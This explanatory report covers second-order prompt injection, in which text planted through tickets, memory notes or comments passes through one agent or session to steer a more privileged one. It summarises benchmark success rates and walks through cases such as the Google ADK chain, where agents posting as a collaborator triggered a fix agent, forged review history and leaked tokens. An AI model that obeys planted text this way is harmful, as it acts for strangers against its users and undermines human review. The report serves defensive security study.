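# Second-order prompt injection: how text left behind by one AI agent can steer another

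## What is second-order prompt injection?

Second-order prompt injection occurs when text from an untrusted source steers an AI agent that never read that source. A different agent, or an earlier run of the same one, reads the text first and leaves something behind, such as a code comment, a note for later or a line in a log. The second agent then reads what was left and acts on it. This is dangerous because a stranger who was only allowed to post a comment may end up steering an agent that can change files, send email or publish software.

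### Agents, harnesses and sessions

A large language model by itself takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as file access or email, that carries out tasks in several steps. In the usual loop, as *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the model writes out some reasoning, emits a tool call in a fixed format and pauses while the tool runs. The tool's output then goes back to the model, which chooses the next step.

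The software around the model, called the harness, does the rest. It assembles the model's input, runs the tools and stores the files. It also determines where a session begins and ends. A session is one bounded stretch of work with its own conversation history, and when it closes, that history goes. Whatever survives and can be read in a later session is the persistent state. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, count agent memories, workspace files, databases and the stored data of connected applications among it. They write the model's input at any given step as

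*C* = *A*(*I*, *H*, *p*, *q*)

where *I* stands for the developer's instructions, *H* for the history of the session so far, *p* for the part of the persistent state that the system has fetched, and *q* for the current request. *A* is the procedure that puts the four together. A hostile note that nobody fetches never becomes part of *p* and so does nothing, however long it sits on the disk.

### Why a model can take material for orders

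The model receives *C* as one continuous text containing the user's request, the developer's rules and a paragraph from a stranger's web page, and it has only a limited ability to give one more weight than another. Lan and colleagues call this context flattening. Developers can put markers around outside material, but *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that the model processes markers and material as a single sequence. Untrusted text can therefore imitate trusted text.

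Some mixing of instructions and data is intentional. An agent that repairs software has to read bug reports and let them shape what it does, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls the mixing deliberate. Newer systems still mix the two. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (November 2026) starts from a prompt that combines the task with emails and web pages that untrusted parties may have written.

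Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, which has largely been solved. In SQL injection, a visitor to a website types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. The fix is to send the command and the visitor's entry separately, so that the database engine never treats the entry as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a language model can't separate instructions from data in this way, because it only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls the two flaws similar. Both sources attribute the problem to data and instructions sharing a channel, but NIST's comparison might lead a reader to expect a similar fix. David C's caution seems the safer guide, because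 detecting suspicious text, or training a model to favour instructions over data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology does not contain.

### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection is text that a model reads as material but follows as an instruction, against the wishes of the person it works for. The name dates from 2022. Early work mostly considered direct injection, in which the user is the attacker and types into a chatbot to override its developer's rules. In indirect injection, a third party writes the text and leaves it where the system will find it. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a system to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in theirs telling the model to approve the application. NIST notes that the user is often the person harmed by indirect injection.

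Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They tried it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose sidebar could read the page a user had open, including text the user couldn't see. They also built test applications on GPT-4, with mock versions of search, email and memory.

One demonstration by Greshake and colleagues already contains the second-order idea. They gave a chat application a simple store for notes, and in the first session, planted text led the model to save part of that text there. After they reset the agent, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory. It then followed the planted instruction again and talked like a pirate, a harmless effect the researchers had chosen for the test. This single demonstration used prepared content and depended on the user asking for the old notes,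 so it showed that the attack is possible but not how often it works. The researchers also raised the possibility that a model could write an injection into memory shared with other applications.

### The second-order case

In the full form of second-order prompt injection, untrusted text reaches an upstream agent, which then leaves an artifact. The artifact can be anything readable later, such as a commit (a saved change to code), a comment, a memory note, a log, a scheduled task or a settings file. A privileged downstream agent then reads the artifact. "Privileged" means that the agent's credentials or tools let it do things that the source of the untrusted text could not.

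In a hypothetical software project, anyone can open a ticket. A visitor reports a spelling mistake in the installation guide and adds, as if this were already decided, that the heading on the welcome page should be green. A triage agent reads and sorts new tickets and writes a daily summary for the maintainers, but it cannot edit the website. Its summary that day lists two items: correct the spelling in the guide, and make the welcome heading green. That night, a maintenance agent that can edit the site reads the summary, treats it as a list of agreed work, and makes both changes.

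The visitor has now edited the site without permission. The triage agent need not have been tricked, since it only summarized a ticket, which was its job. But the ticket was clearly from a stranger, while the summary carries the triage agent's name. Anyone who checked the source of the maintenance agent's input would have found the project's own software. This loss of origin, which makes untrusted text look as if a trusted source wrote it, is called laundering.

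### Three older ideas

Security researchers knew parts of this problem long before language models. One part is stored cross-site scripting. In cross-site scripting, a website passes a stranger's script to a visitor's browser, which runs it as though it belonged to the site. OWASP's *Types of XSS*, a reference page from a web-security foundation, distinguishes a reflected form from a stored form. In the reflected form, the site sends the script straight back, for example in an error message. In the stored form, the site first saves the script in a database, forum or visitor log, and a victim fetches it later.

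The term "second-order" was in use for such delayed attacks by November 2004, when Ollmann (2004), in *New Whitepaper*, announced a study of them on a security mailing list. The study, *Second-order Code Injection Attacks*, includes a case about visitor statistics. A web server logs what each browser reports about itself, and an attacker puts a script in that field. The script does not run until an administrator opens the statistics page. Ollmann writes that the application that lets the code in is often not the one that triggers it. Cowan (2004), replying on the same list, recalled a 1998 discovery that code planted in a computer's index of file names would run when the administrator searched the index. Ollmann also warns that data marked safe for one application may be unsafe for another. This applies to the green heading because the visitor's sentence could do little harm to an agent that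 only wrote summaries.

Both attacks take effect after a delay and on a different reader, but the same defence does not work for both. A website can stop a stored script from running by encoding it on output, which OWASP calls the easiest and strongest defence in most cases. There is no equivalent encoding for an English sentence that a model has to understand. A script must also survive storage intact to work, whereas Xie and colleagues stress that an injected instruction may keep its influence after being summarised or reworded.

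The idea of a confused deputy explains the role authority plays in second-order prompt injection. A confused deputy is a program that has powers of its own and is led to misuse them by someone it acts for. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates code, at a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write to its home directory, where it kept usage statistics, and users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user could not have done this alone. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler acted on authority from two sources and could not specify which one it was using to open each file. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it, so that users can pass on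 only the rights they have.

David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because, unlike Hardy's compiler, they can't be repaired; one can only reduce the risk and limit the damage. Lan and colleagues add that the compiler was unclear about whom it was serving, whereas an agent is unclear about what the person it serves intended. David C also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing a party's text should have its privileges cut to those of that party. This rule would have worked for the maintenance agent only if the harness had correctly identified whose text it was handling, and the summary appeared to be the triage agent's.

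Taint tracking is the classic way to preserve that knowledge. It marks untrusted data and everything derived from it. The programming language Perl has a taint mode, which stops a program from using outside data to affect anything else outside the program. According to *10.2. Perl*, a section of a programming guide, command-line arguments, certain system settings and all file input count as tainted, and tainted data generally can't be used, even indirectly, in a command that changes files. Even a file that the program wrote itself is therefore treated as untrusted when the program reads it back, whereas a harness that loads an agent's old notes as trusted guidance does the opposite.

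Xie and colleagues borrow the related idea of taint propagation, the flow of untrusted information through a system until it reaches a point where it can do harm. In the project with the green heading, a mark on the visitor's sentence would have had to pass from the ticket to the summary, and the editing tool would have had to refuse any text that carried it. In an ordinary program the mark can follow the data from one variable to the next, but it can't be tracked this way through a model, because any word of a summary may depend on any word of the input.

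### Two uses of the term

In 2025, the security company AppOmni used "second-order prompt injection" to describe one agent recruiting another. In ServiceNow's business software, text in a ticket led a harmless agent to enlist more powerful ones. The trade press adopted the phrase, but TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* wrongly describes the low-privileged agents as malicious. In AppOmni's account, the agent was an ordinary one, and a person with few access rights had written the text.

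Academic papers more often use the terms "stored" or "cross-session" injection. Xie and colleagues define cross-session stored prompt injection as influence that persists in the system's state, enters the model's input in a later session, and changes what the model does there. They assume the attacker has no special access and cannot edit the agent's memory directly. They classify attacks by how the text arrives and, independently, by how long it lasts, with two categories for each.

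| | Within one session | Across sessions |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct** (the user supplies the text) | A user types text that overrides the developer's rules. | A user's text ends up in the agent's memory and affects a later session. |
| **Indirect** (outside material supplies it) | A web page steers the agent that is reading it. | A web page leaves its trace in a note, and the note steers a later session. |

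Another common label, "memory poisoning", can apply to more than one category in this scheme because it names the store that the attacker corrupts. Xie and colleagues observe that widely used prompt injection tests, including AgentDojo and InjecAgent, mainly cover single sessions. A good result on those tests is therefore weak evidence about the right-hand column.

The table has no axis for authority or the number of agents involved. The green heading belongs at the lower right. AppOmni's case belongs at the lower left because the recruiting happens while the first agent is still working, but the agents that do the damage still get their instructions from another agent. This report therefore uses "second-order prompt injection" in both senses, to mean any prompt injection that reaches an agent through something that another agent, or an earlier session, wrote or triggered. The term excludes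 plain indirect injection, in which one agent reads hostile text and acts on it in the same session, as well as poisoned training data and attackers who can write to an agent's memory without going through an agent. It also excludes the different meaning in *CommandSans* (2025), where the injection targets the filter meant to remove injections.

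## By what steps does planted text come to act later?

Xie and colleagues describe four stages that planted text has to get through to affect a later session: injection, persistence, incorporation and activation. In the project with the green heading, injection happens when the triage agent reads the visitor's ticket. Persistence happens when the triage agent puts the heading into its daily summary, which outlives the session. Incorporation happens that night, when the maintenance agent opens the summary and its contents enter the model's input. Activation is the edit to the page. The attack fails if any stage fails. The triage agent might leave the heading out of the summary, or the maintenance agent might never open the summary, or might open it and leave the heading alone.

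### What has to survive

The notation that Xie and colleagues use separates what a system stores from what the model sees. Capital *P* stands for the entire persistent state, and here small *p* stands for one item in it, whether or not anything has fetched it yet. They write the survival of planted text, π, from session *s* into the next session as

π ⇝ *p*, where *p* is in *P*(*s* + 1)

The wavy arrow means "gives rise to". The agent handled π during its normal work, which left *p* in storage when the next session opened. The stored *p* can be a summary or an index entry rather than a copy of π. The attacker does not have to be present when a later session reads *p*, or know what the user will ask.

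Storing a text can also make it more harmful. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document about a new supplier, in which an attacker has placed a payment instruction valid until 30 June. The agent saves the payment details as a preference for that supplier but drops the date. In July it follows the expired instruction and pays an invoice into an obsolete account.

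### Multiplying the stages

Xie and colleagues calculate how often an attack works from start to finish as

success rate = write rate × incorporation rate × activation rate

The write rate is the share of attempts that leave the planted content in storage, so it covers both injection and persistence. The incorporation rate is the share of those stored cases in which the content enters the model's input in the later session. The activation rate is the share of incorporated cases in which the agent then does what the attacker wanted. Because each rate counts only the cases that survived the previous stage, their product is the share of all attempts that end in activation. This is true by definition, whether or not the stages influence one another. The separate rates are useful because they show where attacks fail, and an agent that seldom stores planted text needs different protection from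 one that stores it but seldom acts on it.

The researchers built XSPI-Bench, a set of 486 cases in e-commerce, travel and finance, to measure the three rates. They tested five models on it, with three repetitions, in an agent system modelled on the OpenClaw harness. The agent had a persistent memory, a workspace of files and 14 tools, including email and file management.

Each run begins in a fresh sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment. The agent receives the attacker's request and may write something to storage. The researchers then end the session, delete the conversation and open a new session, keeping only the stored state. In the new session, the agent receives an ordinary user request with nothing hostile in it. Because the earlier conversation is gone, any influence it has on the second session must have come through storage. The researchers detect writes by comparing the storage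 before and after, incorporation by tracing what enters the model's input, and activation by comparing the agent's answer or tool calls with the attacker's goal.

On average, 41.9% of attempts succeeded. In e-commerce the rates, in per cent, were as follows.

| Model | Write | Incorporation | Activation | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 37.0 | 93.3 | 100.0 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 68.4 | 84.6 | 88.4 | 50.9 |
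| MiniMax-M2.7 | 93.7 | 77.4 | 62.1 | 44.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3 | 74.4 | 39.6 | 28.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5 | 98.7 | 68.8 | 66.2 |

For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the formula gives 97.5% × 98.7% × 68.8% = 66.2%. Out of 1,000 attempts, 975 would reach storage, 962 would come back in the later session, and 662 would change what the agent did. GLM-5.1 would store only 370 of the 1,000, but 345 would come back and the agent would act on all of them. The table lists 34.6% rather than 34.5% because it averages three runs. GLM-5.1 would rank as the safest model in the table on storage alone, but the most dangerous on the second session alone.

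Over all models and domains, the average rates are 77.4% for writing, 86.3% for incorporation and 64.6% for activation. Their product is 43.2%, while the average success rate is 41.9%. Both figures are correct, because the formula holds for one set of attempts, and an average of several products usually differs from the product of the averages. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 alone, the average rates in e-commerce are about 67.3%, 96.0% and 84.4%, which multiply to 54.5%, but the two models' actual success rates average 50.4%. The product is too high because it combines a fairly high write rate with a high activation rate, and neither model has both, since the one that acts on everything stores little.

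The published rates imply roughly where attempts failed across the fifteen combinations of model and domain. About 23 of every 100 attempts never reached storage, about 11 were stored but not retrieved, and just under 25 were retrieved but did not have the effect the attacker wanted. Most failed attempts against GLM-5.1 failed at the writing stage, while most of those against DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Llama-3.1-8B failed at activation. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, stored 85.0% of the planted texts in travel but had the lowest attack success rate of all there, at 7.5%, which may reflect limited ability more than caution.

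Chen and colleagues also found that attacks failed most often between the agent reading the planted content and acting on it. They ran each of their benchmark's 310 cases once on each of 24 combinations of harness, memory system and model. The planted content persisted in 84.2% of cases, and 59.6% of those produced the harmful outcome, so the attack succeeded from start to finish in 50.3% of all cases. In the later session, the agent recalled the content in 76.1% of all cases, but the content influenced its decisions in only 53.7%. When it did, the harmful outcome nearly always followed.

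Both experiments tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attacks on it succeeded 53.1% to 73.6% of the time across the domains of XSPI-Bench, and 53.2% to 64.5% of the time across the eight combinations Chen and colleagues tried. The cases and agent systems were different, so the agreement is some evidence that the results are not specific to one test set. GPT-5.5 is more recent than GPT-5 mini, but attacks on it still succeeded 41.0% to 61.0% of the time in the same study, so being newer did not give it much protection.

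### Storage that is always read and storage that has to be searched

How readily planted text returns to the model's input depends on the type of storage. Some stores are loaded automatically at the start of every session. In XSPI-Bench these were a working memory and a file of standing instructions. Other stores, such as an archive of old notes, enter the input only when the agent searches them. In an earlier version of their study, with 162 cases and three of the models, Xie and colleagues found that attacks through the always-loaded stores succeeded more often with each model than attacks through text the agent had to retrieve. They attribute the gap to the extra step of searching the archive, without which the planted text has no effect.

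Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, a broader study that compares attacks on language models with the stages of a malware campaign and catalogues known cases. In retrieval-dependent persistence, the planted text stays in a document, an email or a calendar invitation and has no effect until a search or a tool call retrieves it. Whether that happens depends on how relevant the text is to a later request. A planted note about the welcome page, for instance, is likely to resurface only when somebody works on that page. In retrieval-independent persistence, the text sits in the application's long-term memory, such as the "saved information" in Google's Gemini or the "memories" in ChatGPT, and enters every later conversation whatever its subject.

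Brodt and colleagues describe reactivation as probabilistic when it depends on retrieval and as guaranteed when it does not. The guarantee can only be that the text reaches the model, not that the agent will act on it. In XSPI-Bench, more than a third of the texts that reached the model did not have the effect the attacker wanted. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier on Security, 2026), a plain-language version of their account, describes a persistent attack as compromising an application "for good", which is also too strong. When Chen and colleagues had agents clean up their own memories after a successful planting, the agents removed or neutralised the planted content in 86.3% of cases, but in only 56.1% did they remove it and keep all the legitimate memories.

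The difference between the two types of storage is more useful to a harness designer than the overall average, because developers decide which stores load automatically. When a store loads automatically, an attack has one fewer point at which it can fail, so Xie and colleagues regard always-loaded storage as the main place to strengthen defences.

### Facts, actions and preferences

Success rates also vary widely with the attacker's goal. In XSPI-Bench, attempts to make the agent state a false fact succeeded 73.6% of the time. Attempts to make it act outside the user's request or omit part of it succeeded 35.5% of the time. Attempts to make it favour a particular option, such as one seller's product, succeeded only 6.8% of the time.

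Xie and colleagues attribute the gap to what each aim requires of the model. Models normally treat new material in their input as information about the world, so they can take in a false fact without changing how they work. In the earlier version of the study, the agent repeated the false fact every time that fact reached its input. A planted preference has to override what the user has just asked for. When the user set a budget and the stored note favoured an expensive option, the models usually kept to the budget. Results for planted actions varied most from model to model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro carried out the planted action in 92.6% of e-commerce attempts, while GPT-5 mini did so in none of its travel attempts.

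The figure for preferences offers little reassurance. Even within XSPI-Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was an exception, following planted preferences in 41.2% of finance attempts, though with a spread of 26.8 points between runs. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence against a general rule. In its test, the coding agent Claude Code, running on Claude Haiku 5.5, viewed a mock shopping page. An image from one seller contained a request to remember to rank that seller's product first in future, although the product had the lowest score. In a new session, without the page, the agent put the product first in 40.0% of cases. The rate was 42.5% when the request was in text and 2.5% when the image contained no such request.

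Both experiments set a planted preference against a legitimate way of choosing, but their results differed widely. The studies used different models and agent systems, so it is hard to isolate the cause of the difference. The results may differ because agents give more weight to a note saved as a standing ranking rule than to one favouring a single product, though neither study tested this directly.

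Wang and colleagues also found that, in each of the two attacked conditions, the agent adopted the attacker's choice in six cases where the check on its memory had found no stored rule. Either the check missed something or the attack influenced the agent in another way. A success rate that counts only activations that depend on a detected write would exclude such cases, so it can be slightly too low.

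### What the test leaves out

The 41.9% is the share of staged attempts in XSPI-Bench that worked on five models and one agent system. It can't show how often such attacks succeed in everyday use, because the benchmark is synthetic. Every attempt has an attacker, every planted text has a later request to match it, and no person reviews the agent's notes in between.

The design also simplifies the route. The attacker's text arrives as a request to the agent, whereas in the cases that matter most for second-order injection it would arrive in a web page or a ticket. The same agent system runs both sessions with the same tools, so a success shows that influence can cross from one session to the next, but not that it can reach an agent with more authority. Because each run starts in a fresh sandbox and ends after a single later request, the planted text is never mixed in with months of ordinary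 notes.

The main experiment by Wang and colleagues shows some of the steps. They wrote 288 synthetic cases, in 192 of which the planted instruction sits in outside material that the agent meets during a harmless task. In one, an imported note gives the wrong company as the recipient for expense reimbursements. Someone then removes the note, and in a new session the user asks for a routine expense summary. The researchers ran the cases on OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini-2.5-Flash. Where the agent had kept the instruction, it later followed that instruction in 59.4% to 76.4% of the cases with outside material, depending on the agent system and model. Changing the agent system made a larger difference (12.5 to 17.0 percentage points) than changing the model (1.4 to 3.1 points).

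These percentages count only cases in which the agent kept the instruction, so they are not comparable with 41.9%. The comparable figures are about 54% from XSPI-Bench (successes divided by writes) and 59.6% from Chen and colleagues. In all three studies, stored text later took effect somewhat more than half the time. They are less informative about how easily text gets into storage. Wang and colleagues, for example, explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention in the first session and allowed one follow-up if it had not saved the instruction.

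Their experiment also shows why a user might not notice. In 55.7% of the cases where an agent had kept an instruction from outside material, it made the attacker's choice and finished the user's task without showing any odd behaviour. In the expense example, the user would receive a complete, orderly summary that contains the wrong company.

### Longer histories and fuller memories

Planted text becomes less effective over time, though slowly at first. Wang and colleagues put zero, two or four unrelated sessions between the planting and the test. Among cases where Claude Code had initially kept the instruction, going from zero to four sessions reduced the share in which it later obeyed from 70.0% to 60.0% with GPT-5, and from 62.5% to 50.0% with Gemini-2.5-Flash. With each model, nine cases that had succeeded with no sessions in between failed after four, while three that had initially failed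 succeeded.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, followed planted text for much longer. They added it once to a tool result, as if it came from a document or message the agent had looked up, and then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. They compared five memory systems, mainly with the model GPT-5.6-Luna. When the agent worked within one domain, four of the systems stored some form of the text in about 98% or 99% of runs. The fifth, Mem0, which has a model extract facts from each session, did so in 61%.

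The memory systems differed much more in what they retrieved. A-MEM, which searches stored notes of whole sessions, returned planted text in 90% of later tasks, while Graphiti returned it in only 33%. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues examined, Graphiti had stored the text exactly, but its search returns short statements about how things relate to each other, and those left the text out. When planted text was retrieved, the agent acted on it in about a quarter of the tasks, or 14% with Mem0. Over a whole sequence of tasks, the agent obeyed the text at least once in between 14.5% of runs (with Mem0) and 45.7% (with A-MEM). Tuning the text to each memory system raised that range to between 30.1% and 71.0%.

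In sequences of up to 60 tasks that moved between domains, the effect faded with distance from the planting in four of the systems. It did not fade in Letta, whose core memory carries over between sessions. Letta's agent still followed the planted text in around 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later, as one would expect if the text can persist without being retrieved.

The result reversed when Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation. Letta then retrieved the planted text in 7.9% of later tasks, down from 55.7%, and the agent never acted on it. The researchers suggest that existing memories affect what Letta promotes to its core memory and how it summarises new material. Always-loaded storage therefore makes planted text durable only if the text gets in, which it may not do when the memory already holds other material.

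The other four systems remained vulnerable under the same conditions, but at a lower rate. Memora did worst, with the agent following the planted text in 5.3% of later tasks. These sequences averaged about 22 tasks, and the agent followed the text at least once in 45.2% of sequences. XSPI-Bench tests only a single later request, so it cannot measure this build-up.

Over long sequences, the four stages can also form a loop. An agent that retrieves planted text and acts on it then writes a record of the session, which may contain the text again. With A-MEM, when the agent worked within one domain, later copies or rewritten notes were the only source in 8.0% of the tasks where planted text came back, and they appeared alongside the original in another 31.7%. These extra versions make cleanup harder, because deleting the original note would have left at least one of them in place in about 40%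 of those tasks. Yang and colleagues also point out that several notes with the same instruction can make it look like an established requirement.

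## How can a comment or commit by one agent set off a more powerful one?

A comment in a code repository can take effect quickly because the site that hosts the code can start an agent as soon as the comment appears, whereas a planted memory note has no effect until a later session. An agent that writes such a comment can therefore start another agent, which may have credentials that the first one lacks.

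### From an event to a running agent

A project on GitHub, a widely used site for hosting code, keeps its files in a repository. If the repository is public, strangers can usually open an issue, which is a ticket, or submit a pull request, which is a proposed change that a maintainer can merge into the project. Strangers can write text in the title, description and comment thread of both.

A workflow is a file in the repository that names an event, such as a new issue, and lists the steps to run when that event occurs. GitHub then starts a temporary machine, called the runner, and gives the workflow a token, which works like a password with limited rights. If a step launches an agent, the harness puts the issue or pull request into the model's input along with the developer's instructions, and the agent works with whatever credentials the workflow has passed to it.

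*GitInject* (2026), a study of prompt injection in such workflows, lists what these agents have to read to do their jobs: pull request descriptions from outside contributors, issues from anonymous users, comments in the code of third-party packages, and web pages. They also hold a repository token, post comments that every contributor can see, and run commands on the runner. The study uses Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out.

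According to *GitInject*, the agent can also trigger further workflows in some configurations. An agent's comment is an event like any other, so it may trigger a workflow that waits for comments.

### Why workflows check the account

A workflow that launched a powerful agent for anyone who asked would let anyone use its credentials through that agent. Developers therefore often require the comment to come from an account with a role in the project. For example, GitHub labels some accounts as collaborators, meaning the repository's owner has given them extra rights.

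GitHub ties each comment to a logged-in account, so a stranger can't pass this check by claiming to be a maintainer. The workflow also doesn't have to detect suspicious text, which is difficult to do reliably.

But the check only establishes which account posted the comment. When people wrote their own comments, the account usually showed who had chosen the words. An agent composes its comments from what it has just read, which may include text from strangers.

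In the project with the green heading, suppose the maintenance agent stops reading daily summaries and obeys only comments from maintainers' accounts. The visitor can no longer instruct it directly. But if the triage agent repeats the visitor's request through a maintainer's account, the maintenance agent receives an order from an approved account. GitHub correctly records which account posted the comment, but that record doesn't mention the visitor.

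### The Google ADK case

*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), an August report for the security company Pillar Security, describes this arrangement in Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a set of tools for building agents. Google develops the Python version in a public repository.

A triage agent there handled incoming pull requests, including those from strangers. It could read and label them and post comments. The maintainers also had a more capable agent, built on Google's Gemini CLI, which they could call by addressing it in a comment. A workflow routed these comments to one of two versions of the agent. One version reviewed code, and the general version took the rest of the comment as its instructions. The workflow was meant to accept calls only from people with a role in the project.

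The two agents were connected through adk-bot, an ordinary GitHub user account that Google's team had given the triage agent instead of registering the agent as an automated application. The account was a collaborator, and the agent used it through a personal access token, a credential tied to a user. The workflow therefore treated a comment from the triage agent as a comment from a trusted person.

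Lisichkin reasoned that a stranger could plant text in a pull request to get the triage agent to post a comment that calls the maintainers' agent, and that the account check would let the comment through. This attack has all four stages that Xie and colleagues describe: the triage agent reads the text, its comment stays in the thread, the workflow feeds the comment to the maintainers' agent, and that agent carries out the comment's instructions. It differs from a memory attack in the third stage, where the comment starts the session that reads it.

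Lisichkin tested this in a replica of the setup in his company's lab, with one of his own accounts in place of adk-bot. At first, the triage agent ignored his planted text. After he rewrote it, the agent posted the comment, the workflow accepted it, and the maintainers' agent started and replied with a list of its tools. Its settings did not restrict its built-in tools, so it could run commands on the runner and reach the workflow's token.

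That token could not change the project's code, only write to issues and pull requests. Lisichkin initially considered this permission weak, but it also allowed editing other people's comments, submitting reviews in the name of GitHub's automation account and withdrawing requests for human review. In his test project, he used these powers to make a pull request's history falsely show that a colleague had asked for an automated review and that the review had approved the change.

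Neither people nor software could therefore rely on the account name to decide what to trust. The workflow would have followed instructions from adk-bot because the account had collaborator status, and a maintainer reading the altered thread would have seen a colleague's name above words the colleague never wrote.

### Google's repository and the replica

Lisichkin describes running this attack only in his test project. Some of its steps had nevertheless occurred separately in Google's repository.

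| Step | In Google's repository | In the replica |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's text determines what the triage agent posts | Yes. Another researcher had made it post a harmless marker. | Yes |
| The triage agent posts as a collaborator | Yes. GitHub displayed the label on its comments. | Yes, through Lisichkin's own account |
| The triage agent's comment starts the maintainers' agent | Not reported | Yes |
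| GitHub's automation account approves a change | Yes, after a real collaborator asked for a review | Yes, as part of a forged history |
| A maintainer merges a malicious change | Not reported | Not reported |

The marker shows that an outsider had already influenced what adk-bot wrote in the live repository. Lisichkin also gave Google a log of other people's injection attempts there, but he does not report that any of them reached a more privileged agent.

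The step in the third row makes this a second-order attack, and Lisichkin demonstrated it only in the replica. The replica is still fairly strong evidence. The workflow files were public, so he could copy the rule that decided whose comments to accept, and anyone could see that adk-bot was a collaborator. He could not copy settings that GitHub doesn't show to outsiders. He also gives no success rate, so his result shows that the path could work but not how reliably.

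### A second path through new automation

The weekend after Lisichkin's first discovery, the project added two more workflows, both built on Antigravity, another Google agent toolkit. One ran an analysis agent whenever an outsider opened or updated an issue or pull request, and the agent posted its findings on selected issues. The other ran a fix agent, which wrote code to resolve an issue and opened a pull request with it. The fix agent started only when a collaborator, member or maintainer posted a short command on the issue.

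The analysis agent also posted as adk-bot. If planted text in an issue led the agent to post the command, the account check would pass and the fix agent would start without a maintainer asking.

In the path through the triage agent, that agent's comment had to carry the attacker's instructions. Here the comment could be just the standard command, identical to the ones maintainers posted. Lisichkin shows a collaborator using the command on a real issue, after which adk-bot opened a pull request. The attacker's instructions would reach the fix agent separately, because it read the issue's title, description and every comment itself. A filter that inspected the triggering comment for hostile content would have found none. Although the fix agent read the stranger's text directly, the attack is second-order because another agent that had read that text gave it permission to start.

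A safeguard limited which commands the fix agent could run, but Lisichkin found several ways around it. Commands on that runner could access adk-bot's token, a Google API key, and a key for a Google Cloud service account, which is an account for software. He demonstrated the whole chain on video, from planting an issue to stealing the token.

It is less certain what a thief could have done with these credentials. The workflow file declared permission to write to the repository, but this applied only to a temporary token that the workflow did not use. The thief's access to the repository would have depended on the scope of adk-bot's own token. Lisichkin acknowledges that public information did not reveal whether that token could push code into the main version of the project, although his timeline calls it broadly scoped. Google later confirmed that the cloud key gave access to services including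 Vertex AI, its platform for AI models, within a project reserved for managing GitHub.

### Google's reply and the remaining safeguards

Lisichkin reported the triage path on 2 June 2026 and the path through the new automation on 5 June. Google accepted both reports. By 2 July the project had removed the workflows described in the second report, and on 21 July Google confirmed that it had fixed the problem.

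Google also hardened the repository in response to the report on the triage path and credited Lisichkin publicly, but it paid no reward. It reasoned that pull requests do not merge automatically after a bot's review, so an attacker would still have to deceive a maintainer, and its reward programme excludes software supply-chain attacks that depend on deceiving people. On the second report, Google judged the impact to be smaller than it looked because code goes through an internal import and review before it enters the codebase. Lisichkin was still waiting for the final decision on that report when Pillar published his account on 3 August.

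Lisichkin credits human safeguards with keeping the repository from being compromised. He names required human review, the separation of duties between people, and branch protection, which blocks changes to a project's main version unless they meet set conditions. Google's internal import added another barrier.

These safeguards protect the code that people install. They would not have stopped the fix agent from giving away credentials, since that could happen before anyone reviewed its work. The attack through the triage agent targeted the human reviewer, using forged approvals to persuade that person to merge the code. Google was right that this attack needed a human mistake, but the false evidence in the thread would have made that mistake easier to make. A reviewer who read the proposed code carefully and ignored the thread would have had a better chance of catching the attack.

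### Was it the first real-world case?

Pillar Security calls its finding the first practical, real-world case of agent-to-agent exploitation in a production system. Google's team was indeed using these agents in a live repository for software that other developers build on. The word "exploitation" is harder to justify, because Lisichkin reports no case of an attacker using one agent to start the other, and he demonstrated that step in a replica.

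The mechanism was not entirely new either, since in 2025 AppOmni had described one ServiceNow agent recruiting others. Pillar's finding differs because it concerns one organisation's working installation and a check meant for human maintainers. It may be the first published case of this narrower kind, but Lisichkin does not survey earlier cases to establish this.

The most accurate description of this case is a confirmed weakness in a live system, with a working attack in a replica. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* classes the case as an incident, meaning that harm occurred, rather than as a hazard. But the entry's explanation, which the monitor labels as AI-generated, counts the demonstration of an attack path as harm and adds no evidence of an actual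 attack.

### When planted text reaches the powerful agent directly

In July 2026, researchers published three other findings about coding agents that resemble the ADK case but involve plain indirect injection, with no intermediate agent. They show which problems would remain if no agent could start another.

#### GitLost

GitLost is the security company Noma Labs' name for a weakness in GitHub Agentic Workflows, which lets users describe a workflow in ordinary language and have an agent carry it out. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*, Noma examined a workflow that started when somebody assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and text and posted a comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

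Noma wrote an issue that resembled a request from the company's sales leadership. The agent responded by copying introductory files from both public and private repositories into a public comment. GitHub had protections against this, but they failed after Noma tried variations of the text. The attacker needed no credentials or programming skill.

Checking the account behind the triggering event might have made no difference. A legitimate employee could trigger it by assigning the issue while sorting the day's tickets, even though the stranger supplied the text.

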